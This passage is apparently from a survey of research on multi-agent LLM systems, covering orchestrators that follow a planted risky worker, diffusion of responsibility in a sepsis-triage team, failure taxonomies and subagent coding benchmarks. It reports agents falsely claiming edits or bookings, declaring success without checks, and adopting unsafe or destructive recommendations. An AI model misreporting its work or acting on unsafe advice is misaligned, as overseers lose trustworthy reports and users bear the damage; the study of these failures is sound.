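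The study covers 27,826 valid runs on 16 combinations of orchestrator and agent software. When another worker's evidence contradicted the risky worker, the orchestrator still followed the risky worker's advice or let that worker act in 72.0% of cases on average, with rates ranging from 48.0% to 100.0%.

This is the closest available measurement of whether orchestrators act on warning signs, but it is not a rate for everyday false reports, because the researchers planted the bad worker and the measurement covers only cases in which a contradiction arose. Such cases were also uncommon. Mao and colleagues list 760 runs in which a worker kept its authority after a contradiction. They used a language model to judge the traces, and its verdicts agreed with expert labels well but far from perfectly.

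More often, the orchestrator had no contradiction to consider. When eight orchestrators running in a coding tool called OpenCode could choose how many workers to consult, they had no evidence against any worker's response in 73.2% of tasks. Requiring them to consult all four reduced this to 48.8%, and reduced the share of cases in which they adopted an unsafe recommendation from 63.8% to 33.5%. Even then, when one worker recommended something dangerous, a safer response was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%.

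Mao and colleagues also recorded how often proposals were independently verified before being acted on. This happened in 46.8% of tasks in OpenCode, 37.0% in Pi and 19.0% in OpenClaw. Part of the difference comes from which responses each tool delivers to the orchestrator. Even when the software had started every requested worker, a safer response was visible to the orchestrator in 65.6% of OpenCode tasks but only 20.0% of OpenClaw tasks. An orchestrator that appears to ignore a warning may therefore never have received it. The model also made a difference within OpenClaw, where GLM-5.2 checked before acting in 62.7% of tasks and Minimax-M2.5 in 7.5%.

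Labels also influenced the orchestrators. Mao and colleagues could label a worker as belonging to the orchestrator's own model family or to another one, regardless of which model it actually used. Reversing these labels raised the share of tasks in which the orchestrator obtained the risky response from 25.9% to 74.6%. Even after contradicting evidence had arrived, swapping the displayed model names raised adoption of the risky advice from 58.0% to 69.9%.

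When all four workers responded and a contradiction reached the orchestrator, the risk spread in 13.4% of tasks if the orchestrator changed course before the first action, and in 56.5% if it changed course afterwards. Tasks were not randomly assigned to these groups, so some of the gap may come from differences in task difficulty, but a correction made after a deletion can also prevent less of the damage.

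In a trial with the orchestrator Minimax-M3, hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 scores across the three tools. Requiring verification before each action improved six of eight scores in OpenCode and in Pi, but worsened six of eight in OpenClaw. Requiring a check apparently does little good when the software does not provide the evidence. An orchestrator can also judge poorly and still have good final outcomes. Kimi K3 left less harm behind than any other orchestrator in OpenCode, yet it sided with the risky worker in 92.0% of contradicted cases.

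### Teams in which nobody owns the result

Sometimes every report about a subtask is true, but nobody checks whether the assembled result is acceptable. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this with a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had 400 patient records and two goals: catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and spend an average of at most $1,000 per patient.

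No program could meet both goals on the test set. The set contained 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis, and the program had to treat at least 27 of those 28. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge costs $500, so the cheapest way to catch enough cases costs (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient. The experiment measured which goal the agents gave up, using a single agent's choice as the standard.

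More capable models did not reliably make safer teams in an experiment where either one agent wrote the whole program or an orchestrator divided it into eight modules for eight workers. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's, by about 59 percentage points. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 1 and 5 with two less capable models. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to limit misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

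Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which agents that would prevent a harm when working alone fail to prevent it in a team. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the traces and record whether any agent tested the assembled program on real data, noticed a harmful result and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams tested less often and noticed less harm than agents working alone, and they were less likely to try to fix the harm they did notice. Workers kept to their own modules and sometimes explained the problem away or left it to others.

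The researchers then estimated how much of the gap these behaviours account for. Across all five models, a single agent caught 24.1 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than a team did. The gap shrank to 18.4 points after they controlled for testing, 16.8 after they added noticing harm, and 3.9 after they added attempted repairs. Attempted repairs produced the largest drop, which suggests that finding a problem helps little if no agent tries to fix it. However, the researchers did not assign these behaviours at random, and the model that labelled them had access to each run's outcome. On the recommender task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model, Opus 4.7.

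Several remedies did not work reliably, including a group chat, reviews of each worker's module, and reviews explicitly focused on safety. Telling all eight workers that each was personally responsible for the whole system did not close the gap either. In the most successful arrangement, one worker was the safety lead, responsible for the assembled program and allowed to change any file. The orchestrator also wrote a document with the safety requirements before dividing the work.

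| Change to the team | Gain in sepsis cases caught | Gain left after controlling for testing, noticing and repair |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 points | 3.2 points |
| Safety document | 15.2 points | 14.4 points |
| Safety lead | 26.4 points | 6.4 points |
| Safety document and lead | 31.8 points | 12.0 points |

The document and the lead seem to help in different ways. Accounting for testing and repair removes most of the lead's estimated benefit, as one would expect if the lead helps mainly by doing that work. The document's estimated benefit hardly changes, and Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the document made workers more cautious in their own modules.

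The combination also brought teams close to the single agent on the recommender task for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind. On a third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals, Opus 4.1 teams with an independent ethics lead scored better on ethics than a single agent. All the teams used Claude models, so the remedies may work differently with other models.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested a version of making the orchestrator responsible for the whole result. They required workers to escalate safety concerns to it, but this did not close the sepsis gap. However, their orchestrator had no tools for editing files and depended on workers to notice problems first. The successful safety lead was instructed to look for problems in the assembled program and could repair them directly.

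## Taxonomies built from failed multi-agent runs

In the experiments on merging and false reports, researchers chose a failure in advance and set up conditions that could produce it. Other researchers read the traces of finished runs and sort what went wrong, which can turn up failures that nobody thought to test for. The best-known result is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, or MAST, which Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) presented in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* Later work on agent failures often borrows its categories, although the runs it was built from used models that are now old.

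### From traces to categories

Cemri and colleagues collected more than 150 traces from five systems, averaging over 15,000 lines each. Two of the systems, ChatDev and MetaGPT, imitate a software company in which each agent plays a role. Another, HyperAgent, uses a planner to direct workers that search, edit and run code.

The researchers used grounded theory, a method that derives categories from the material rather than from a prior hypothesis. Annotators attach a short label to each stretch of a trace where something goes wrong, compare it with earlier labels, and continue until further traces yield nothing new. This produced 14 failure modes in three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and task verification.

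A list like this is useful only if different readers apply it in the same way. Three annotators therefore labelled the same traces independently, and the researchers measured their agreement with *Cohen's kappa*:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of decisions on which two annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each marks a failure as present. κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The correction matters because most failure modes are absent from most traces. If two annotators each mark a mode as present in 10 of 100 traces, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the traces by chance. If they actually agree on 94%, then κ = (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.67.

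The annotators' kappa was only 0.24 on the first five traces. They then rewrote definitions, split some failure modes and merged others, and reached 0.92 on five new traces and 0.84 on five more. The paper's headline figure of 0.88 is the average of those last two rounds, which covered ten traces in total.

Reading every trace by hand would have taken too long, so the researchers gave the definitions and some examples to OpenAI's o1 model. On ten traces that people had also labelled, the model agreed with the human labels 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. It found 77% of the failures that people had marked, and 83% of the failures it marked were correct. Checking for 14 modes in each of ten traces takes 140 decisions, and the published scores imply that a failure was present in about 21 of them. A program that always answered "absent" would have been right about 85% of the time, with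 a kappa of 0. The test also included only one or two examples of a typical mode, too few to show how well the model recognises any particular one.

The final version of the paper, from October 2025, used a language model to annotate 1,642 traces from seven systems, so nearly all the labels behind its percentages come from the model.

### Checks that miss the point

Three of the 14 failure modes concern verification and apply directly to cases where agents finish their subtasks but not the task. Three others can contribute to the same result.

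| Failure mode | Share of all labels | What it could look like in the trip example |
|---|---|---|
| Premature termination | 6.2% | The orchestrator delivers the itinerary before anyone has bought the concert ticket |
| No or incomplete verification | 8.2% | Nobody adds up the three prices |
| Incorrect verification | 9.1% | The orchestrator adds them up and accepts $1,040 as within budget |
| Disobeyed task specification | 11.8% | The hotel worker books a $450 room despite the $400 limit |
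| Withheld information | 0.8% | The hotel worker learns how far away the hall is and doesn't report it |
| Ignored input from another agent | 1.9% | The orchestrator overlooks the worker's warning about the distance |

The most common failure mode, at 15.7%, was repeating a step that an agent had already done. This wastes time but doesn't necessarily leave the task unfinished.

The final version illustrates weak verification with a chess program that ChatDev wrote. The program compiled and went through ChatDev's review phases, but nobody had checked it against the rules of chess, and it was unusable. Compiling is a local criterion that almost any program can meet. The rules are easy to look up, so a tester could have checked the parent goal by, for example, trying to move a rook diagonally.

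A check can also fail because an orchestrator misreads a worker's report. In one HyperAgent run, a worker returned output it described as just an example, and the planner took it as proof that the tests had passed. In another run, the editing worker reported an edit it had never made.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar case in a pipeline of agents that estimated probabilities for prediction markets. The later stages did not check whether the evidence from earlier stages had any substance, and the pipeline committed to a confident estimate. The paper suggests that such failures could be predicted from the design, since a strict sequence gives later agents no opportunity to check earlier work.

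MAST has no failure mode for correct parts that don't fit together. An annotator would probably label the original trip "no or incomplete verification", which describes the missing check but not the faulty division of the task. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) comes closer with a mode called "delegation without integration", for which the nearest MAST equivalent it finds is ignored input. It also argues that some MAST modes, such as losing the conversation history, apply only when agents share one process, and don't arise when each agent keeps its own context. Many workers in current coding products keep their own context, so MAST's categories fit them imperfectly.

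### Shares of labels and rates of failure

The percentages in the table are shares of all the labels that annotators assigned, and one trace can have several labels, so the table doesn't show that 6.2% of tasks end too early. The figures in the March version are consistent with 382 labels on 151 traces, or about 2.5 per trace. Of these labels, 120 (31.4%) concern verification. They would affect 120 traces (79%) if no trace had more than one of them, but only 52 traces (34%) if they overlapped as much as possible. The published 31.4% is below this range, so it isn't even a rough estimate of the share of runs with a verification failure.

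The shares also changed as the study grew.

| Group | March 2025, 151 traces | Final version, 1,642 traces |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 37.2% | 44.2% |
| Misalignment between agents | 31.4% | 32.3% |
| Task verification | 31.4% | 23.5% |

The researchers added systems and tasks between the two versions, so the smaller share of verification failures doesn't necessarily mean that verification improved. A share can also fall because another kind of failure becomes more common. Most of the traces came from GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the shares describe a particular set of systems from 2024 and 2025.

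*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) studies single agents that diagnose faults in computer services. It presents a breakdown of failures across its own traces, but all 14 percentages match MAST's published figures. They are almost certainly MAST's own figures, not a replication of its final shares. Two independent samples would hardly agree so closely, and the breakdown attributes 32.3% of the failures to misalignment between agents, although each of these agents worked alone. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) also applies MAST to this kind of work, but its team included several of MAST's creators.

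### Mistakes in successful runs

A labelled mistake may not have caused the failure, so researchers who want to know which mistakes matter have to read successful runs too. The final version of the MAST paper examined some successful runs and found verification failures in them. Jha and colleagues give separate figures for three models, drawn from their own traces. The table shows how often a run contained incorrect verification.

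| Model | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

Incorrect verification separated failed from successful runs better than any other failure mode, while repeated steps were common in both. This difference is partly due to how incorrect verification is defined. If an agent reaches a wrong diagnosis and then confirms it, that counts as incorrect verification, whatever caused the wrong diagnosis. The label may therefore mark the last missed chance to catch an error rather than the error itself.

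In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for debates, in which several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. They built a taxonomy from 3,211 debates that ended with a wrong answer. In 94.9% of these, the agents failed to recover from an error, and in 83.4% the group's decision process was flawed, for example because the agents agreed too early.

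The first figure is not very surprising, because a debate that ends with a wrong answer has, almost by definition, not recovered. The comparison with 500 successful debates is more informative. Of these, 91.2% also contained at least one error. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%, but coordination failures appeared in 14% of the successful debates and 53% of the failed ones, and a persistent misreading of the question appeared in 8% and 60%, respectively. This is consistent with the sepsis experiment, where teams and single agents differed more in whether they tried to fix a problem than in whether they noticed it. But the agents in these debates all worked on the same question, so the study provides little evidence about requirements that get lost when an orchestrator divides a task.

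### Errors that teams absorb

Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026), in *MASIF*, studied *implicit failures*, which are mistakes that a run recovers from or that do not decide its outcome on their own. For example, a web agent might open the wrong page, notice and go back. They examined 1,828 traces and found at least one implicit failure in 54.3% of the successful runs and 75.2% of the failed ones. MAST's collection supplied 1,048 of the traces, so the study is not independent of MAST.

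The researchers also recorded what happened to each of the 3,044 implicit failures.

| What happened next | Share |
|---|---|
| The same agent corrected the error | 20.3% |
| The same agent found another way forward | 14.3% |
| The orchestrator changed course | 9.8% |
| Another worker repaired it | 1.4% |
| Nobody repaired it, and later steps carried it forward | 17.6% |
| Other outcomes, such as a simple retry or an error with no effect | 36.6% |

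Agents recovered from their own errors far more often than other workers repaired them. This may be because an agent usually notices a failed step at once and fixes it before another worker is involved. Still, these figures give little support for relying on the next worker to catch mistakes. Successful runs also contained unrepaired errors, which made up 51 of the 225 implicit failures in those runs, so a correct final answer does not show that the work behind it was sound.

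Huang and colleagues then tested whether repairing an implicit failure would change the outcome. They restored a run to the point of the error, corrected the faulty step and let the agents continue. As a control, they restarted the run from the same point without changing anything. With MetaGPT on a set of exam questions, 1.0% of failed runs succeeded in the control and 47.2% succeeded after the repair. Repairs clearly helped in four of the seven combinations of system and task.

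On one set of mathematics problems, 49.4% of the failed runs succeeded after the repair, but 42.1% succeeded in the control, which restarted them without any change. Many of those runs had failed partly by chance, and without the control a researcher would have credited the repair with all of the successes.

This experiment gives better evidence about causes than labels alone. But Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the corrections, and at least some of the agents ran on much smaller models, so a correction may have supplied part of the solution as well as removing the error. The corrections also had no clear benefit on the two sets of web research tasks, which resemble delegated office work more closely than exam questions do.

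### Which agent was responsible

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TraceElephant, a benchmark built from 220 failed runs of three agent systems. For each run, experts identified the agent responsible and the *decisive step*, the point at which failure became inevitable.

By this definition, the decisive mistake can come after the first visible one. Suppose the hotel worker writes "booked" after a payment error, and a checker assigned to inspect the trace approves the report. The team could have recovered until the checker missed the error, so TraceElephant holds the checker responsible. If no one had the job of catching the error, it would hold the worker responsible. Adding a checker shifts some of the blame to verification even if the workers behave exactly as before, so a count of responsible agents partly reflects how a system assigns duties. MAST,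 by contrast, lets an annotator label both the false report and the failed check.

A language-model agent acting as annotator, given the full trace and the correct answer to the task, identified the responsible agent in 65.9% of cases but the decisive step in only 30.3%. When Chen and colleagues removed the record of what each agent had been given as input, accuracy on the decisive step fell to 19%. If the hotel worker ignores the concert, for example, an annotator can't tell from the output alone whether the worker disregarded an instruction or never received one. Disregarding an instruction calls for a better worker, while a missing instruction calls for a better prompt from the orchestrator. Letting the annotator rerun parts of the task raised accuracy on the decisive step to 33.3%.

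People also find these judgements difficult. The table compares three of the studies. Chen and colleagues report Krippendorff's alpha (α), which also corrects for chance agreement. Pitre and colleagues use the Jaccard index (J) and an F1 score. The Jaccard index is the number of labels both annotators chose divided by the number at least one chose. The F1 score combines the share of correct labels found with the share of assigned labels that are correct.

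| Study | Question about the trace | Agreement between people | Language models compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues | Which of 14 failure modes occur? | κ = 0.88 | κ = 0.77 |
| Pitre and colleagues | Which broad kinds of failure occur? | J = 0.82 | F1 = 0.91 |
| Pitre and colleagues | Which specific kinds occur? | J = 0.73 | F1 = 0.84 |
| Chen and colleagues | Which agent was responsible? | α = 0.72 | 65.9% correct |
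| Chen and colleagues | Which step was decisive? | α = 0.64 | 30.3% correct |

The studies use different measures, so the table can't rank them. Within the last two, however, agreement falls as the question becomes more specific. Annotated traces show more reliably that a kind of failure occurred than where it began.

Annotators can also miss failures. Two people reviewed 73 implicit failures that Gemini had marked in a sample of 45 traces, and both accepted 64 of them. But they found another 21 errors that Gemini had missed, and both people independently found only five of these. According to Huang and colleagues, the missed and disputed cases often depended on evidence far apart in the trace. Mismatches between two workers' results often do too, because the relevant decisions may be thousands of lines apart, so this kind of annotation may undercount integration failures.

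### Whether better models are enough

Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models alone will not remove the failures in MAST. They compare agent teams to human organisations, which can fail catastrophically even when their members are highly capable. Their attempts to improve ChatDev, including changes to verification, raised its success rate but left many failures. This shows that the failures were hard to fix with the models of the time, but not what a much better model would do.

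*MAESTRO* offers some support. In it, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 12 multi-agent systems repeatedly with different models and tools. They found that a system's architecture usually affected its cost and reproducibility more than the choice of model did, and that larger models did not consistently improve results. But *MAESTRO* takes its three types of failure from MAST, so it does not independently confirm them.

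Jha and colleagues tested a design change more directly. They moved the planning and record-keeping from the model to an ordinary program, and left the model to judge one component of the computer service at a time. On average, agents then scored seven times as high on a measure that rewards getting most repeated attempts right. The choice of model also mattered, since Gemini 3 Flash made fewer errors than the other two models in the original design.

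Reorganising a team does not always help. In the debates Pitre and colleagues studied, neither explicit roles nor a hierarchy reduced the overall failure rate, and increasing the team from three to seven agents made no significant difference. Letting the agents retrieve evidence had a larger effect, reducing failures from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions.

In the CooperBench coding experiment, the gap between two peers and a single agent narrowed with GPT-5.5, but in the sepsis experiment the gap was widest for the most capable model. The conjecture therefore holds so far in its modest form, that better models leave some coordination failures in place, but the stronger form, that the model hardly matters, does not fit the evidence.

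The comparison with human organisations also assumes that someone other than the agents designs the organisation. That was largely true of ChatDev, whose developers fixed the roles and phases in advance. In Claude Code's dynamic workflows, the model writes the program that divides the job and merges the results. A better model could divide the work better and include an end-to-end check, so the model's quality could no longer be separated from the organisation's.

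## The same coding agents run with and without subagents

Researchers have also run the same agents on the same tasks with and without subagents, because the trace of a failed run can show where a team went wrong but not whether the same model would have done better alone.

### 354 tasks with workers switched on and off

Li and colleagues, whose traces supplied several of the earlier examples, gave 354 programming tasks to Codex running GPT-5.4, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5, and Kimi Code running Kimi K3. Each product attempted each task once with subagents available and once without, using the same model, prompt and time budget, for about 2,124 runs in all. When subagents were available, the orchestrator still decided how to use them, so the comparison measures the effect of making them available, not of any particular division of work.

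The published results for each benchmark imply the following totals.

| Product | Solved alone | Solved with workers | Change | Tokens used with workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 146 (41.2%) | 154 (43.5%) | +2.3 points | 3.31 times as many |
| Claude Code | 164 (46.3%) | 122 (34.5%) | −11.9 points | 1.41 times as many |
| Kimi Code | 155 (43.8%) | 136 (38.4%) | −5.4 points | 2.36 times as many |

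The two declines are statistically significant, but the gain for Codex is not. The average run also took longer with workers in 14 of the 15 combinations of product and benchmark. Of the 366 cases that a product solved in both modes, only 46 were solved at least 20% faster with workers.

Claude Code's results varied most. On SWE-bench Verified, where each task is to fix one reported problem in an existing program, it solved 83% alone and 59% with subagents. On LoopsBench, which asks for a long series of dependent changes, its score rose from 7.1% alone to 21.4% with subagents.

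The loss is much better established than the gain. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Code solved 29 tasks only when it worked alone and 5 only with workers. In the LoopsBench sample of 28 tasks, the number solved rose from two without workers to six with them. If workers made no difference, there would be a one-in-eight chance that all four extra successes came in the same mode, either with workers or without.

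The effect of workers seems to depend as much on the product as on the length of the task. Li and colleagues conclude that workers help more on longer tasks. Averaged over the three products, the effect on the share of tests passed rose with the size of the program, from −8.3 points on RepoZero, where agents translate libraries into another programming language, to +4.3 on LoopsBench. But Claude Code accounts for nearly all of the loss on RepoZero, where it solved 24 fewer tasks with workers while the other two products solved one or two more.

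Chance also affects the results, since each product ran only once per mode. Codex solved 71 of the 100 SWE-bench tasks in each mode, but nine of the 71 differed between modes.

### Running out of time and overwriting files

Li and colleagues then read all 1,062 runs with workers alongside the matching runs without them. They found 804 instances of 28 failure patterns in 650 runs. Two people labelled each run independently, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.77. The table lists the three most common patterns and the six most relevant to agents finishing their subtasks but not the task.

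| Pattern | Instances | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Budget exhaustion | 154 | The orchestrator starts so many workers that too little time is left for essential work |
| Early termination | 128 | A worker stops before finishing |
| Overwritten deliverable | 120 | One agent replaces a file that another has written for delivery |
| Incomplete brief | 23 | A worker does not receive all the requirements for its subtask |
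| Unverified global completion | 18 | The orchestrator declares success without fully checking the merged result |
| Missing verifier result | 17 | A worker assigned to check the work does not return its findings in time |
| No implementation owner | 14 | Nobody has the job of writing a required part |
| Merge after verification | 7 | The result changes after its check |
| Missing contract | 5 | Workers build connected parts without agreeing on an interface |

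The first three patterns make up half of all instances, and the last six make up 10%. The usual problem in these runs was visibly unfinished work rather than a false or premature claim of success. Overwriting is the exception among the common patterns because it breaks the persistence clause: a file that was correct when its worker reported it no longer exists in the result. Uncoordinated writes of all kinds accounted for 62.9% of the instances in Codex, whose orchestrator and workers often edit the same folder at the same time.

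These counts do not show what caused a run to fail. They include the run with the omitted export list and the run with the overwritten geometry library, both of which passed their official tests. They may also undercount the rarer patterns, since a run that hits its deadline before the merge ends before a missing contract would become visible.

The seqtk run is an example of early termination. Kimi Code's orchestrator waited for a batch of 20 workers until time ran out. Only two had reported completion, so most of the subtasks were unfinished as far as the orchestrator could tell, and no agent claimed otherwise. The orchestrator never began its planned integration and final tests, and the program passed 92 of 440 tests.

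That result was good by the experiment's standards. On ProgramBench, the benchmark that seqtk comes from, Kimi Code passed an average of 1.7% of tests with workers and 1.5% alone. Its runs averaged about 40 minutes in both modes. Most of them probably hit the time limit, so the scores reflect the deadline more than the effect of delegation.

Another Kimi Code run is a closer example of agents finishing their subtasks but not the task. The agents had to rebuild tailspin, a program that highlights log files. Seventeen workers investigated how the original behaved, and none wrote any code. The orchestrator waited for their reports, started planning the program itself and ran out of time, passing 0 of 785 tests. The verifiers run also scored zero, but its orchestrator had not assigned the core module to anyone, while the tailspin orchestrator meant to do the missing work and started too late.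 An earlier deadline for the investigations might have prevented the tailspin failure but not the verifiers one.

Claude Code failed on tailspin too. Its workers studied ten areas of behaviour, and further workers criticised the findings until the deadline, when the program still did not compile. In a port of the hopscotch-map library, the orchestrator made the opposite mistake. It had already put a finished, checked program in place, but it spent its last minutes waiting for a worker it no longer needed. The run ended without a final answer, although the program passed all 39 tests.

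Workers can also spoil each other's checks. In one Claude Code run, two workers kept test data in the same temporary folder, and each deleted and recreated the folder. One of them unknowingly went on testing with the other's files. A handoff check that accepts a worker's own test results would miss this, because the tests did run.

### Runs in which workers helped

Li and colleagues also examined 131 pairs in which the run with workers did better or finished much sooner. These pairs were chosen because of their outcomes, so they show how workers can help but not how often.

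Some workers caught mistakes by independently checking the orchestrator's assumptions. In a LoopsBench task on computer security, the orchestrator wrote a set of exercises while a worker studied the cryptography. The worker found that the attack on reused random numbers depended on a property of the P-256 elliptic curve, so the orchestrator generalised its code. The program passed every check, while the single agent's version failed. In another run, a worker examined the original library and found the correct column headers for a data file. Both findings arrived while the orchestrator could still change the program, unlike the 17 missing verifier results.

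In other runs, the orchestrator benefited from having two attempts to choose from. Codex's orchestrator and one of its workers each built a replacement for the game Halite, and the orchestrator combined the worker's maps with its own message handling. The result passed 292 of 391 tests, while the single agent's program did not compile. Workers saved time when the pieces were clearly separate. Kimi Code rebuilt the text-extraction library justext in 468 seconds with eight workers, compared with 734 seconds alone, because the workers handled supporting files and checks while the orchestrator wrote the core algorithm.

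### More time, newer models and the price of a small gain

*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* tested agents in Codex, either alone or with permission to delegate to subagents, on 30 randomly drawn tasks from each of two benchmarks. In NL2Repo, agents write a Python library from a written specification. ProgramBench also supplies the original program, which agents can run but not read. The agents had up to four hours and could stop when they considered the job done.

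| Model and benchmark | Tests passed alone | With workers | Cost alone | With workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, NL2Repo | 67.7% | 70.6% | $3.02 | $11.56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ProgramBench | 76.2% | 77.4% | $5.69 | $18.32 |
| GPT-6 Sol, ProgramBench | 69.5% | 71.0% | $1.77 | $5.52 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, ProgramBench | 79.5% | 84.2% | $5.50 | $14.30 |

All costs use GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. The gains are small compared with the noise, since two runs of the same setup on one task differed by about 7 points on average. A single task accounts for 2.5 of the 4.7 points that GPT-6.1 Sol gained. At equal cost, the single agent did at least as well as the agent with subagents.

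With GPT-5.6 Sol, the workers hardly divided the programming. In one set of 30 ProgramBench runs, the orchestrators started 331 workers, and only two wrote any of the program's code. The rest ran the original program to learn how it behaved. The researchers therefore asked whether a single agent could do this itself. On 16 hard tasks, they instructed it to try out the original program's whole interface before writing code, and to check every recorded behaviour before finishing.

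| Model | Tests passed alone | Gain from workers | Gain from the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4% | +8.8 points | +6.7 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.5% | +6.0 points | +0.8 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.5% | +2.8 points | −1.5 points |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the instruction raised the cost by 50% and workers raised it by 275%. But the instruction's benefit came mostly from a few tasks, and its median gain was only 1.3 points, compared with 4.9 for workers. GPT-6.1 Sol already worked for about twice as long before stopping, which may be why neither remedy helped it much.

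The researchers read 17 of GPT-5.6 Sol's solo runs by hand and found that every one ended right after a check passed. The checks were often too narrow. On a database tool called skeema, the agent's tests never connected to a working database. On a typing program called gittype, the agent merged normal output with error messages before comparing them with the original program's, so the comparison didn't show that its program sent errors to the wrong place.

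A smaller repetition ran Claude Code with Opus 5.5 on ten tasks from each benchmark. On ProgramBench, its average score was 90.7% alone and 95.5% with workers, at 3.1 times the cost. In the study by Li and colleagues, Claude Code passed less than 2% of ProgramBench tests in either mode. The newer runs used a better model, different tasks and far more time, so the earlier results may not apply to users who can let an agent work for hours.

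### 34 matching examples and 235 failed tests

In a further experiment, the researchers told agents to continue each time they stopped, until a budget of up to 20 hours ran out. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent worked alone on delta, a program that displays differences between files. After 6 hours, the output of the agent's version matched the original's exactly on all 34 examples supplied with the task. The agent could still compare the two programs on other inputs, but it had to choose those inputs itself.

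The agent wrote a generator of random test cases, and in its last 6 hours, it spent 79% of its rounds of editing and testing on fixing cases from the generator. After each round, the program passed an average of 0.006 more hidden tests, down from 0.69 in the first 6 hours. At the end, the program still failed 235 of 949 hidden tests. Many of these covered features the agent had almost stopped testing, such as submodules and navigation.

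A separate run with workers lasted 4.3 hours and passed 143 of those 235 tests. Over the comparable period, its orchestrator gave out 36 new assignments by feature, so the workers kept returning to unfinished areas.

The single agent had no handoffs, no merge and no completion reports to trust, yet it still passed its own checks without meeting the parent goal. Removing workers therefore does not remove the problem. An orchestrator that assigns work from a list of features has a reason to look at other areas once one seems finished.

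This is one pair of runs, on a task the researchers chose because a single agent scored low on it and adding workers helped a lot. The comparison also counts only tests that the single agent failed. But workers kept their lead on delta when the researchers compared longer runs at equal cost. At $260, the run with workers passed 84.0% of the tests and the single agent passed 75.2%. In shorter runs, giving a single agent the same instruction to split the work into modules closed at most a quarter of the gap.

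A single agent can also get a fresh look at a program by restarting with an empty conversation. The researchers restarted one every three hours and let it continue from the existing code. With GPT-6.1 Sol on delta, two such series reached 91.7% and 89.3% at a total cost of $153. At that cost, the run with workers had reached 90.1%, and a single agent that kept its conversation had reached 82.5%. But with GPT-5.6 Sol, the restarted agent was still at least 5.5 points behind the run with workers, so losing the old conversation does not explain the whole benefit of using workers.

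Other tasks show what a user avoids by doing without workers:

- On solar, which compiles programs for the Ethereum blockchain, the run with workers ended at 46.0% and the single agent at 66.4%. The orchestrator had added an error check that rejected valid programs containing import lines. It then ran 27 tests, all on one-line programs that could not trigger the fault.
- On lua, a programming language, nine workers each wrote one library. Two of the libraries needed access to the core's record of active function calls, which no agent provided. This accounted for 69 of the 76 tests that only the single agent passed.
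- On quinn, a networking library, one worker's module made every client call wait 30 seconds. The team passed 68.4% of the tests and the single agent 96.7%.

The failures in lua and quinn came from dividing the work and integrating the results, as with the controlled interface changes in STALE. In solar, the orchestrator itself broke the program, and two repeat runs also finished with lower scores than the single agent, mostly because of tests they had never passed. A single agent can make the same kind of edit, but across all the extended runs, only runs with workers ended with a program that did not build (2 of 30, compared with none of the 38 runs without workers).

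The evidence favours a single agent for short tasks with good tests. The case for subagents is stronger when a task has many separate features and the agent has stopped finding its own mistakes. Even then, restarting the agent or telling it to test more widely may achieve much of the same benefit for less money.

### When to wait and what to delegate

The seqtk orchestrator lost because it waited for all its workers. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza et al., 2026) describes the opposite mistake. The researchers built their own system for running teams and tested it on all 200 ProgramBench tasks. Some orchestrators had to wait for their workers, while others could keep working. With brief instructions, those that could keep working scored about 6 points lower. In the runs the researchers read, these orchestrators often relied on incomplete results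 or stopped while workers were still busy. The gap closed when the instructions included collecting every report first.

The two results suggest that an orchestrator should collect every report but set a deadline that leaves it time to finish any missing pieces itself. Neither study tested this rule.

Teams in this experiment scored higher than single agents, at three to seven times the cost. To compare ways of spending the extra money, Samway and colleagues calculated

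η = (R_team − R_alone) / (C_team − C_alone)

where R is the average score and C the total cost, so η is the number of points gained per additional $100. Using workers only for exploration and planning gave η = 3.8. Using them for planning, programming and checking gave 1.4, for about the same score at twice the cost. With a cheaper model, GPT-5.6 Luna, as the workers, η was 51.0 for planning and −12.0 for programming, meaning that the cheap programmers made the result worse than a single strong agent's.

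This fits the Codex runs in which nearly all the workers investigated and almost none wrote code. Which work is best to delegate also depends on the task. ProgramBench agents have to discover what a program does, and several workers can do that at once without touching the same files. On Commit0, a benchmark that supplies the file layout and the outline of each function, delegating the programming worked best. Samway and colleagues found the largest gains on easy tasks, but *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* found them on hard ones.

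### Equal budgets and work outside programming

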